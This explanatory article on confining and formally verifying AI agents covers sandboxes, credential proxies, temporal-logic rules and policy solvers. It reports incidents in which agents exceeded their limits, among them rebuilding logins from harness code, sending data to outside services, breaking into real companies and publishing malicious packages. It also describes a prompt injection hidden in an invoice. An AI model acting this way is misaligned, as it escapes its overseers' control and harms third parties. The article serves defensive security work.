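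Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read and write files in its current folder but not change files elsewhere. In the invoice office, a limit like this would keep the payment agent from editing the policy that governs it. But the agent may still be able to read files it cannot change, and Anthropic warns that without network limits a compromised agent could send sensitive files out. The file limits also protect the network limits, because an agent that could rewrite any file might add a server to the permitted list.

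The safest network rule is to block every connection by default. All traffic goes through a proxy, a program that relays connections, and the proxy blocks any destination not on a short list. Nobody then has to predict which server an attacker will use. The payment agent might need only the bank and the supplier register on its list.

Data can still leave through the permitted servers. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that a sandbox with any outgoing access can leak whatever the agent can read. A coding agent, for example, usually needs GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Anybody can open an account there, so an agent with access to the whole site could post company files to an attacker's project. To prevent this, the proxy has to check the name of the site, which project a request concerns and what the request would do there.

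Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are safer outside the sandbox, because any program running inside it may be able to copy them. Developers can reduce the damage by narrowing what a token permits, but Anthropic's engineers point out that this relies on an assumption about what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep getting more capable. The engineers instead keep such tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and the agent calls its tools through a proxy. Anthropic notes that a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker.

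An agent's permissions should also expire when its task ends. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its work requires. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions in advance, but an agent's needs change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in a software project. Within the user's account, it needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then its context contains text from the page, which could influence a model that works out the new permissions from that context. Clearing the context first avoids this but discards work the agent may still need.

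Repetitive work is easier to confine. The invoice office could issue the same kind of permission for every invoice, allowing one payment to one registered supplier and expiring after a few minutes.

### What Microsoft moved out of the agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. In August 2026, when the agent had been in production for a year, two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, explained its redesign in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*. Four early failures, none involving an attacker, had prompted the redesign.

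| What the agent did | What allowed it | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, it read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, had a researcher complete the login, and saved the new tokens | The agent could read the harness's files | Run the harness and issue credentials outside the agent's machine |
| It sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service because it had no tool for reading images | Open network access | Refuse outgoing traffic by default |
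| It came across a customer's credential, repeated it in its report on the investigation, and stored it in memory along with a reminder not to use it | Secrets in tool results reached the model | Remove secrets from tool results first (an internal pilot) |
| It shut down a virtual machine after a logging failure interrupted its five safety checks, because a past case looked similar | The agent had permission, and the approval policy did not cover the route it took | Have an independent guard score each action's risk (still in development) |

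The original design ran the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code written by the model on one machine. The agent could therefore inspect any check the harness ran on its commands, then change, stop or bypass it. Such a check fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. The new design keeps the harness in a separate runtime and gives each agent a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system). Microsoft rejected containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers on one host share a kernel. The agent can install packages and start programs freely inside the microVM, but it can reach the harness only through a narrow interface.

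The agent's tools still have to log in to other services. When the version-control program git asks for a credential, it receives an opaque handle instead. Git includes the handle in its request, and a proxy outside the microVM checks that the tool call which asked for the handle is still active, that the request is going to the authorised address, that it asks for the approved operation, and that the handle is unused. If all four conditions hold, the proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request. A handle for one GitHub project does not work for another, whereas a list of permitted site names would not distinguish between projects on the same site.

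Microsoft's security overview of the product, however, describes this step in two ways. In one, the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. In the other, a separate service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In the second case, the tool may be able to copy the real token, even if it holds it only briefly.

The product's network settings are also looser than the design, and the protection they give depends heavily on what each customer chooses. Microsoft's *Network Controls* lists "Unrestricted" as the default mode, in which the agent can reach any internet address, and recommends it only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. That mode would not prevent another screenshot from going to an unknown service. Customers can instead set a list of permitted addresses or route traffic through their own private network. Even with a private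 network, traffic from the product's connectors still travels over the public internet, and an administrator can let traffic to code repositories, package registries and remote MCP servers bypass the company's firewall.

Mehta and Agarwal want the redesign to reduce human review. They argue that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. In the production system they describe, the agent reads freely but still needs approval before any change, and it cannot delete anything. They want the guard to replace most of these approvals by assessing the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard might let the agent restart a disposable test machine that has clearly stopped responding, but refer the same action to a person if the target were critical or a safety check had failed to run. They call this the least settled part of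 their design. Microsoft's documentation describes an autonomous mode in which the agent makes changes under its own identity without approval, so the article's approval rule may not apply to every customer.

A user's approval can also extend what the agent can do. If the agent's own identity lacks permission for an operation, the user may see a prompt, and accepting it runs the operation with the user's credentials.

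Because colleagues share one agent, a junior employee might use it to do things that only an administrator may do, which is another case of the confused deputy problem. To prevent this, Microsoft sets up the environment according to the caller's role before the model starts reasoning. The role determines which tools the agent has, which memory it can read or change, and which credentials the proxy will supply. The agent may have less authority than the caller, but must never have more. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) applies the same rule to chains of agents. At each step, software exchanges a broad credential for a narrower, short-lived one, and no agent receives more authority than the agent that called it. The planning agent in the invoice office could then give the payment agent permission to pay one invoice, but not general access to the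 bank.

Microsoft has kept finding gaps. In one case, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different channel that skipped the checks, which broke Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked. In another, an MCP server could expand what it offered after a customer had approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change.

### When the sandbox holds but permits too much

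During the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s hacking exercises of July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions without any failure of the sandbox. AISI's *Incident Report* traces these to 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. They didn't need to, because the institute had given them open internet access so that they could download tools.

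Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure is a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The agents ran in separate virtual machines, but they could all write to the same public website. An operator who wants agents to stay independent therefore has to consider every outside place where they can leave each other text.

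AISI gives several causes. Errors in some prompts made the task seem impossible within the intended limits, although agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents to keep away from real people. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess this quickly enough as models improved.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A list of permitted sites would probably have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service that the agent used to contact people. It might not have protected the software project, because an agent may well need GitHub to download tools. To protect the project, the proxy would have had to allow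 downloads from GitHub but block new accounts and posts. A human maintainer refused the malicious code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

Bhushan calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to go beyond its task. In a containment failure, the agent defeats the controls. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the agent already had the access it used. The institute is now adding detailed network controls to these exercises, as it had already done for its other evaluations, and will require a reason each time someone wants to grant internet access.

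### When the sandbox is open by mistake

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic never intended the models to have internet access, and the prompts stated that they had none, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

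Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most damaging access. In four runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

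That last incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. An agent's normal work may not reveal that a network path is open, so an operator has to test for open paths.

The false statement in the prompts probably made matters worse. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence of the real internet in a biased way, which let it keep treating its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Instead of telling the model that it has no internet access, Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet", an instruction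 that still applies if the configuration is wrong.

In a later test, Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A proxy that blocks all outside traffic avoids this failure because it does not use the model's reasoning. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned.

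Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to block all outside connections by default except the one to the model, to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic's own review found further sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

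Isolation can fail even when it is configured correctly. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached another company's systems.

### How much damage confinement allows

Confinement limits the damage to whatever the remaining permissions allow. Suppose the invoice office's proxy supplies a credential for one payment per invoice, of at most £5,000, to a supplier in the register. If the hidden line in the PDF fools every agent in the chain, the office can lose at most £5,000 on that invoice, and only to a registered account. This limit holds however persuasive the attack is, and also if there is no attack and an agent misreads a digit. But an office that handles 1,000 invoices a month could still lose up to £5 million a month unless the proxy also limits the total. Confinement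 also cannot distinguish a correct payment of £4,000 from a mistaken one, just as it could not have stopped Azure SRE Agent from shutting down a machine it had permission to shut down.

Even this limited guarantee has a substantial trusted base. The kernel and the virtual machine's boundary must have no flaw that the agent can exploit. The proxy must handle all outgoing traffic and check it correctly, and the whole system must be configured as intended. The register must be outside the agent's control, or the limit on who gets paid means little. The UK institute's incident and Anthropic's four came from configuration choices or errors rather than a broken kernel, so checking the settings deserves at least as much effort as choosing a stronger sandbox.

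Permissions must also be narrow, which is harder with agents than with ordinary software. Microsoft (2026) warns that a misconfigured permission may have a larger impact with an agent than with a traditional service account, because the agent can work across several systems in one task. A virtual machine can enforce a permission that is far too broad as reliably as a sensible one, so someone still has to decide exactly which payments, files and servers each task requires, and write that decision in a form the proxy can apply.

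## Writing safety rules that a machine can check

A proof shows only that a system obeys the rule as written. If the invoice office's rule accidentally permits two payments for one bill, the office can pay twice even after engineers prove that its payment software obeys the rule. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call this false assurance. They reviewed research on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents, and concluded that the bottleneck is writing the rules correctly.

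### Safety, liveness and time

Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), each using one of the agent's tools. In the invoice office, the plan for one bill might be *receive, approve, pay*. Carrying out a plan produces a trace, a step-by-step record of what happened, and the plan satisfies a rule if its trace does.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a payment before approval. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the payment of every approved invoice. An agent breaks a safety property at a particular step and nothing later can undo the breach, so software can refuse that step. A liveness property has no such step, because the payment may still come while the agents are running. A deadline fixes this, because "paid within 30 days" is broken once 30 days pass without payment.

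The office needs both, because agents could obey every safety rule in this section by never paying anybody. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues favour measuring a system by its safe success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly without breaking any rule.

Temporal logic is a notation for rules of this kind. It starts from facts that are true or false at each step, such as `pay` and `approve`, and combines them with "not" (`!`), "and" (`&`), "or" (`|`) and "if … then" (`->`). It then adds operators for time:

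- `X a`: there is a next step, and a is true there.
- `F a`: a is true now or at some later step.
- `G a`: a is true now and at every later step.
- `a U b`: b is true now or at some later step, and a is true at every step before that.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), the rule that every approved invoice gets paid is written `G (approve -> F pay)`. Standard LTL describes runs that never end, but plans end, so Dantas and colleagues use a version for finite traces, in which "every later step" means every step up to the last.

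### "No payment before approval"

Take a single invoice, and let each step of the trace be one action. The obvious first attempt follows the English "no payment until approval":

```
!pay U approve
```

It contains a mistake that is easy to miss. The operator `U` requires the approval to happen eventually, so the office would break this rule by rejecting a fraudulent invoice and never paying it. The English word "until" leaves the point open, but a formula has to settle it. The corrected version also allows the case where no payment ever happens:

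```
(!pay U approve) | G !pay
```

Now suppose that the bookkeeper approves the invoice, the bank's confirmation arrives late, and the payment agent tries again and pays twice. The trace still satisfies the formula, which places no limit on what happens after the approval. A count repairs it. Let Aᵢ(k) be the number of times anyone has approved invoice i in the first k actions, and Pᵢ(k) the number of times the agent has paid it. The rule is then:

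```
Pᵢ(k) ≤ min(1, Aᵢ(k))    for every invoice i and every step k
```

Before approval the right-hand side is 0, so the agent cannot pay. After approval it is 1, so the agent can pay once. The office has to count payments and approvals separately for each invoice, because with office-wide totals the approval of one invoice could permit payment of another. The limit of 1 prevents a second payment if the bookkeeper clicks "approve" twice. Temporal logic can express this rule with the additional condition `G (pay -> !X F pay)`, which means that no payment follows a payment. It cannot compare two totals that may both grow without limit, so a rule such as "never more payments than approvals" needs a separate counter.

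| Actions on one invoice | `!pay U approve` | Corrected formula | With the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive, approve, pay | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Receive, pay, approve | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Receive, reject | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Receive, approve, pay, pay | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Receive, approve, pay the wrong account | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

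The last row is the fraud from the hidden line in the PDF, and all three versions allow it. The fact `pay` records that a payment happened but not who received the money. A condition that the account must match the supplier register would stop the fraud only if a second rule protected the register, for example by forbidding any change to an account before someone has confirmed it with the supplier:

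```
(!change U confirmed) | G !change
```

This rule has the same form as the payment rule, and it depends on `confirmed` as the payment rule depends on `approve`. Software can check that a confirmation is on record before the change, but not whether the clerk rang the real supplier or the number printed on the fraudulent invoice. And if the payment agent can record approvals itself, it can satisfy every version of the payment rule without anyone looking at the invoice. Each rule therefore needs a second rule about who may supply its facts, and the people and software that supply them become part of the trusted base.

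### How well models translate rules

Few bookkeepers can write temporal logic, but a language model could translate their plain English, perhaps as a draft for staff to approve. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write syntactically well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time. Semantic correctness is harder to achieve. A formula such as `!pay U approve` can be well-formed without meaning what the person meant.

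The review's main figure for semantic correctness comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark pairing 145,918 descriptions of planning problems with correct versions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard input language for planning software. The researchers generated the problems from templates in three toy settings, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. A model receives a description and a file defining the possible actions, and must write a file specifying the objects, the starting state and the goal. Because two files can look different and still describe the same problem, the benchmark turns both the model's answer and the correct version into graphs, fills in any goal facts left implicit, and checks whether the graphs match once the objects are renamed.

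Software could read 96.1% of the PDDL files GPT-4o wrote, and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best result, 34.2%, came from a version of Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained further on the task. Models often made the shallow mistake of adding object types, which are common in published PDDL but absent from two of the three settings. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this mistake.

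Dantas and colleagues give the Planetarium range of 24.8% to 34.2% their lowest certainty grade, Very Low. They adapted their grading system, GRADE, from medicine. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these weaknesses it has: limitations in the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The Planetarium range drops three levels because it has all of them except conflicting results. Very Low means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Seven of the review's nine main claims have this grade, and the other two, including the 90% figure for syntax, are graded Moderate.

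The review's selection of studies has weaknesses. One person chose the 38 studies from a search of six databases in May 2026. Three of the authors later screened 37 records from a repeated search and mostly agreed with one another (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But they found 11 relevant studies missing from the review, and all three authors rejected three of the included papers, which were on temporal logic and support the review's syntax figure.

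Newer results support the low grade. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 was semantically correct on 93% of them without a worked example and 98% with one, and Claude Opus 4.7 was correct on all of them either way. The models could revise their answers twice after automated feedback, but their first drafts already scored between 93% and 98%. Planetarium has been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen its problems in training. The small model gpt-4.1-mini still reached only 27% to 42%, which matters to an office that wants to run a cheap model.

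Rosa and colleagues also tested PDDL 2.1, which adds the numbers and durations an office would need for rules about amounts and deadlines. GPT-5.5's answers matched the reference version in 7% to 13% of cases and Opus 4.7's in 22% to 25%, although at least 93% of each model's answers passed all the automated checks. The true share of correct answers is unknown because the comparison counts some harmless differences as failures. The automated checks cannot be used to determine it either. One of them is a language model critic, and when the researchers compared 24 of gpt-4.1-mini's verdicts with their own, only 13 agreed. The critic had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

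The office mostly needs rules about the order of events, so tests on temporal logic are more relevant than tests on PDDL, which describes tasks. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, most of them generated at random. They turned each formula into English with fixed templates and had three models paraphrase the result. Opus 4.7 recovered the correct meaning in 68% to 69% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 63% to 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and more deeply nested. Some formulas had up to nine nested temporal operators, which makes them far more complex than any office rule. Opus 4.7 scored lower, at 48%, when the researchers put the sentences into everyday wording, as instructions to a robot moving between coloured areas.

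The translation errors were partly due to the English wording. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The steps after translation were much more reliable. Their software found a way to control the robot for 97% of the correctly translated instructions that it supported, and every resulting controller satisfied its formula.

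Requirements from real projects contain their own ambiguities. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one error, the model wrote an "always" rule that required an output to be set the instant the system entered a mode, which the original did not require. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six newer models on 15 requirements from real software documents. They judged current models increasingly viable as assistants when people still check the results.

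That check is difficult for anyone who cannot read the formula. Bayat and colleagues' system translates the formula back into English, using fixed grammatical rules instead of a model, and asks the user to confirm it. This would catch many errors, but probably not the one in `!pay U approve`. The system translates `a U b` as "a holds until b holds", so the bookkeeper would read that there is no payment until approval, which matches the original request. Concrete cases are a better test. A bookkeeper who cannot read formulas can still say whether the office may reject an invoice without paying it, or pay twice after one approval. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest a related aid, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline.

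### Which questions a rule can settle

Even a perfect translator can translate only what people can state precisely. The four conditions that Siu and colleagues set for a secure action help show where precision becomes difficult. For each condition, they define the information a check would need using ideal functions, which they call oracle functions, whether or not anyone knows how to compute that information.

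| Property | Question in the invoice office | What a check needs | Can a formal rule decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | Is the whole run still about paying the bills? | A judgement of what the user wanted and what the run is doing | Only where the permitted steps can be listed |
| Action alignment | Does this particular action help to pay them? | A judgement of the action's purpose | Only where the permitted steps can be listed |
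| Source authorization | Did the instruction come from someone entitled to give it? | The inputs that caused the action, and where they came from | Partly |
| Data isolation | May this information go to this recipient? | The data's origin and a list of permitted flows | Yes, if the labels and the list are correct |

Data isolation is the rule closest to a simple lookup. If R is the list of permitted flows, then (s, s′) must be in R for every source s of the data and every destination s′. Security labels on the data can identify its sources.

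Source authorization also depends on knowing which input the model followed, and Siu and colleagues regard that as an open research problem. FIDES avoids the problem by labelling each output as if the whole context had influenced it, but this approach blocks some legitimate work.

The two alignment properties depend on meaning. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking assistant that is asked to order ingredients and adds a frying pan to the basket because the recipe recommends one. No outsider tells it to buy anything, and it has permission to shop, but it breaks task alignment because the user never asked for a pan. A rule could forbid buying pans, but someone would have to anticipate that case. For routine invoices, a list of permitted steps can replace judgement, but nobody can write such a list for open-ended work.

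Siu and colleagues combine the four properties into one formula, but its source condition has no effect. They want an agent to be able to follow a recipe from an unauthorised website when the user asks for that, so the condition accepts an instruction if its source is authorised *or* the action serves the user's task. The formula also requires every action to serve the task, and any action that meets this requirement automatically meets the source condition. In the paper's example, a recipe page tells a shopping agent to "use payment method ending in 9876". Siu and colleagues call this a violation, but the formula accepts it because the purchase serves the task.

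The same gap would matter in the invoice office, where a model judging the hidden line might classify paying the supplier's "new" account as serving the task of paying the supplier. The source condition would not stop that payment. The office can close the gap by requiring an authorised source for certain values, such as account numbers, however useful the action appears. Software can enforce this rule without understanding the invoice. Less dangerous values, such as an invoice's due date, could keep the exception.

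Siu and colleagues matched the four properties to attacks described in 87 papers and do not claim that the list is complete. They also point out that harmless actions can combine into a harmful one, as when an agent copies a sensitive file into a folder and later makes the folder readable by everyone. Temporal logic is well suited to this case, because `G (copy_secret -> G !open_folder)` permanently forbids opening the folder once the file has been copied, but someone has to foresee the combination to write the rule.

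A language model can act as judge where no rule fits, but Siu and colleagues warn that its judgements may be inconsistent, especially when an attacker writes the input. Safety checks can also stop legitimate work. Siu and colleagues cite an AgentDojo benchmark result in which a detector of injected prompts cut successful attacks by 86% but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

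Formal rules can therefore decide questions of order, number, origin and destination, as long as trustworthy software records the facts. They cannot decide whether the goods were satisfactory or whether a supplier's reason for raising its price is plausible. An office can replace some of these judgements with software checks. If the purchase order fixes the price and the warehouse records each delivery, software can compare the invoice with both, and nobody has to judge the amount when the invoice arrives. People still have to judge the price when placing the order and inspect the goods on delivery. The rule with the count guarantees at most one payment for an approved invoice, but the office relies on the bookkeeper's checks before approval to determine whether it should pay at all.

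## Proving properties of policies and workflows before use

Once the invoice office has written its rules, and before any agent runs, engineers can prove properties of the policy, the workflow that fixes the order of the agents' steps, or the code of the monitor that enforces the policy. The proofs do not cover the language model itself, because nobody can state precisely what it will write in response to every possible invoice. A useful proof therefore has to hold whatever the model writes. It treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests and shows that the forbidden ones never get through.

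### Comparing two policies

Policies rarely stay as first written, because people widen them when a blocked server stops an agent's work. After enough of these edits, nobody can tell what a policy allows by reading it. Testing sample requests reveals a dangerous one only if someone thinks to try it, but an automated solver can check all possible requests at once.

The method turns each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests it allows. A new policy then grants something extra if there is any request r for which this is true:

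```
new(r) & !old(r)
```

A solver for such formulas either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Any values it finds describe a request that the new policy permits and the old one did not. If none exist, the new policy permits no additional requests.

Suppose the payment agent may only send payments to the bank's website, and the office now wants it to look up whether a payment went through. On the web, a GET request reads data and a POST request submits it. A developer rewrites the rule:

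```
old:  host = bank & method = POST & path = /payments
new:  host = bank & (method = GET | method = POST)
```

The solver's first example might be a GET request for the status of a payment, which is what the developer wanted to allow. To look past the intended change, the developer writes down the limit that the new rule should respect, and asks for a request that the new rule allows and the limit forbids:

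```
limit:  old | (host = bank & method = GET)
query:  new(r) & !limit(r)
```

Any answer must go to the bank, because the new rule requires it. It cannot be a GET request, because the limit allows those, so it must be a POST request. Its path cannot be `/payments`, because the old rule already allowed that. The solver might therefore return a POST request to `/payees`, which would add a new recipient to the office's bank account. The developer had dropped the path by accident. Restoring it gives:

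```
fixed:  host = bank & (method = GET | (method = POST & path = /payments))
```

The query now has no answer, because every GET request to the bank is within the limit and the rule allows only POST requests that the old rule also allowed. The proof covers every path on the bank's site, including any the bank adds later. Swapping the two policies in the original query shows which requests a change no longer allows. If neither version of the query has an answer, the policies are equivalent.

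Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used this kind of reasoning for years to check who can reach its customers' data. NVIDIA has applied it to OpenShell, its open-source sandbox for agents. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that reviewing permissions becomes unworkable at the scale at which agents work, and introduces a prover that answers containment queries like the one above with Z3, a widely used solver. According to NVIDIA, the prover checks whether the permissions in its model stay within boundaries that an operator sets, including access that comes from service providers. Provider access matters because what an agent can do with a website depends on both the network rule and what the agent's access token permits there.

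The choice of policy language determines how reliably a solver can answer questions about a policy. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, November 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as a reason for adopting Cedar, an open-source language that AWS originally developed. A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct yes or no. No such procedure exists for comparing policies in a language that permits arbitrary computation, so Cedar's designers left out features that would make policies hard to analyse. InfoQ (2026) contrasts Cedar, which it describes as built specifically for authorisation within applications, with Rego, a more general policy language that also covers infrastructure. Raman also expects Cedar to provide a path to temporal policies, which would let OpenShell express rules about the order of events.

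Google took on an existing language. Its Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for writing conditions, and Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a framework in August that checks CEL policies with Z3. The intended use is policies that AI agents write or rewrite. In one example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 (numbers that identify services on a machine), but only in production. An agent shortens the rule to this:

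```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

Because "and" binds more tightly than "or", the shortened rule opens port 443 everywhere. The verifier reports that the two versions differ, for example on a request to port 443 outside production. Both versions would have passed a test suite limited to production requests.

The framework can also check a policy that has no earlier version to compare it with. The policy author states an assumption and a conclusion, and the solver looks for a request that satisfies the first and violates the second. In Google's example, the assumption is that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the conclusion is that the policy must refuse it. The solver finds a privileged request into production that gets through, because the policy allows such requests in a line that comes before the approval check. The invoice office could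 state its own rule the same way, with "no approval on record" as the assumption and "no payment" as the conclusion.

CEL policies can call custom functions that the solver has no model of. If a possible violation depends on one, the framework returns "Inconclusive", so Google can promise that every violation the framework reports is real. Google says this avoids interrupting automated builds with false alarms, but an office that lets inconclusive changes through automatically has not verified them. The framework also searches deeply nested data only to a depth that the user sets.

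A solver can show the office that a new policy adds nothing to the old one, but not that the old one was right. AWS Greenlight, a service AWS released in preview in December 2026, is meant to help with that too. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a language model drafts the policy from a company's procedures and records of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and any routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. A bookkeeper who cannot read the policy could probably still recognise that it would block a legitimate payment, such as last Tuesday's rent. The service does not yet support multi-agent systems, though AWS plans to add this.

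### Checking a fixed workflow

The network rules above judge each request separately, but a rule such as "no payment before approval" depends on what happened earlier. If a developer has fixed the possible orders of events in advance, software can check all of them against the rule.

Many programming frameworks for agents have the developer lay out a workflow as a graph, in which each node is a step and each edge is a permitted move from one step to the next. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that extracts this graph automatically from code written for four such frameworks and labels each node as, for example, a model, a tool, a router or a person. It then looks for faults in the graph without running any agent. Suppose the invoice office's workflow has these edges, the last of which someone added to speed up small invoices:

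```
start -> read invoice
read invoice -> plan
plan -> bookkeeper approves
bookkeeper approves -> pay
pay -> end
plan -> pay
```

To check that a person approves every payment, Agentproof deletes all the human nodes and follows the remaining edges from the start. It can still reach `pay`, so it reports the path *start, read invoice, plan, pay*. If it could not reach `pay`, every route to a payment would pass through a person. A runtime monitor would detect the unapproved path only when the system followed it while processing an invoice.

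A workflow can pass this check even if it could let the office pay twice on one approval. If a developer adds an edge from `pay` back to itself to retry failed payments, the workflow still passes because every route to a payment goes through the bookkeeper once. Agentproof also has a simpler check, which requires only that the workflow contain a human step somewhere. A workflow in which a person approves the wording of an email would pass it.

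Agentproof checks rules about the order of events by turning each rule into an automaton, a machine with a few states that changes state as events occur. One state means that the run has broken the rule. The tool then searches all pairs of a workflow node and an automaton state that a run could reach together. If none of these pairs includes the violation state, no path through the graph breaks the rule. A graph with |V| nodes and an automaton with |Q| states have at most |V| × |Q| pairs, so the search always ends, even if loops give the workflow infinitely many paths.

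Writing rules in Agentproof's language takes as much care as writing them in temporal logic. One of the paper's sample policies, "Deploy approval", is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. It means that after a deployment, an approval must come before the next deployment. The policy therefore accepts a system that deploys first and gets approval afterwards. As the paper defines the automaton, it also accepts a run that deploys once and never gets approval, because the violation state requires a second deployment. The office's rule `!pay U approve` has no direct equivalent, since the language does not allow "not" on the left of "until". The check that deletes human nodes has to enforce that rule instead.

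Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and seeded with known mistakes. It found structural faults in five of them, such as a step that led nowhere and a group of agents whose conversation could never end. Ten workflows had no human step, and the paper reports one false alarm among them. Its reported precision of 0.75 implies that only three of the other nine were clear violations and that six were arguable. In one case, searching every path revealed a violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes. These results show that the tool finds planted faults quickly, but not how common such faults are in real systems.

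All of this requires a graph before the run begins. An agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one has no such graph. A developer could draw one anyway, with a model node connected to every tool and back again, but it would allow every possible order of tool calls. The check would then show that the agent can pay without approval, but nothing more specific about what the agent is likely to do. Some frameworks also let a running system add agents or change the permitted moves, and a proof about the original graph does not cover the new one. Xavier and colleagues suggest either checking the graph again after every change or forbidding changes. Rechecking would take little time at these speeds, but something outside the agent would have to trigger it every time.

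CaMeL's plans fall in between. Each program is complete before it runs, so a checker could in principle examine it then. But the checker would have to do this for every request, and the office could not know in advance how many programs would fail.

### Permissions that run out

Some permissions are used up when exercised, such as the office's permission to make one payment per invoice. This makes policy changes harder to check, because a change that seems to allow more can break work that used to succeed.

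Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, studied this problem and built a policy language and monitor to deal with it. Agenra keeps an ordered ledger of permissions, each with a quota, and records how often the agent has used each one. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor goes down the ledger and charges the first permission that matches and has uses left. Their introductory example concerns deleting two objects, but it works equally well with payments to two suppliers, Ash and Birch. The old ledger allows one payment to each. The new one widens the first permission to cover both:

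```
old:  1. pay Birch, once            2. pay Ash, once
new:  1. pay Birch or Ash, once     2. pay Ash, once
```

| Payments, in order | Old ledger | New ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Birch, then Ash | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ash, then Birch | Allowed | Birch refused |
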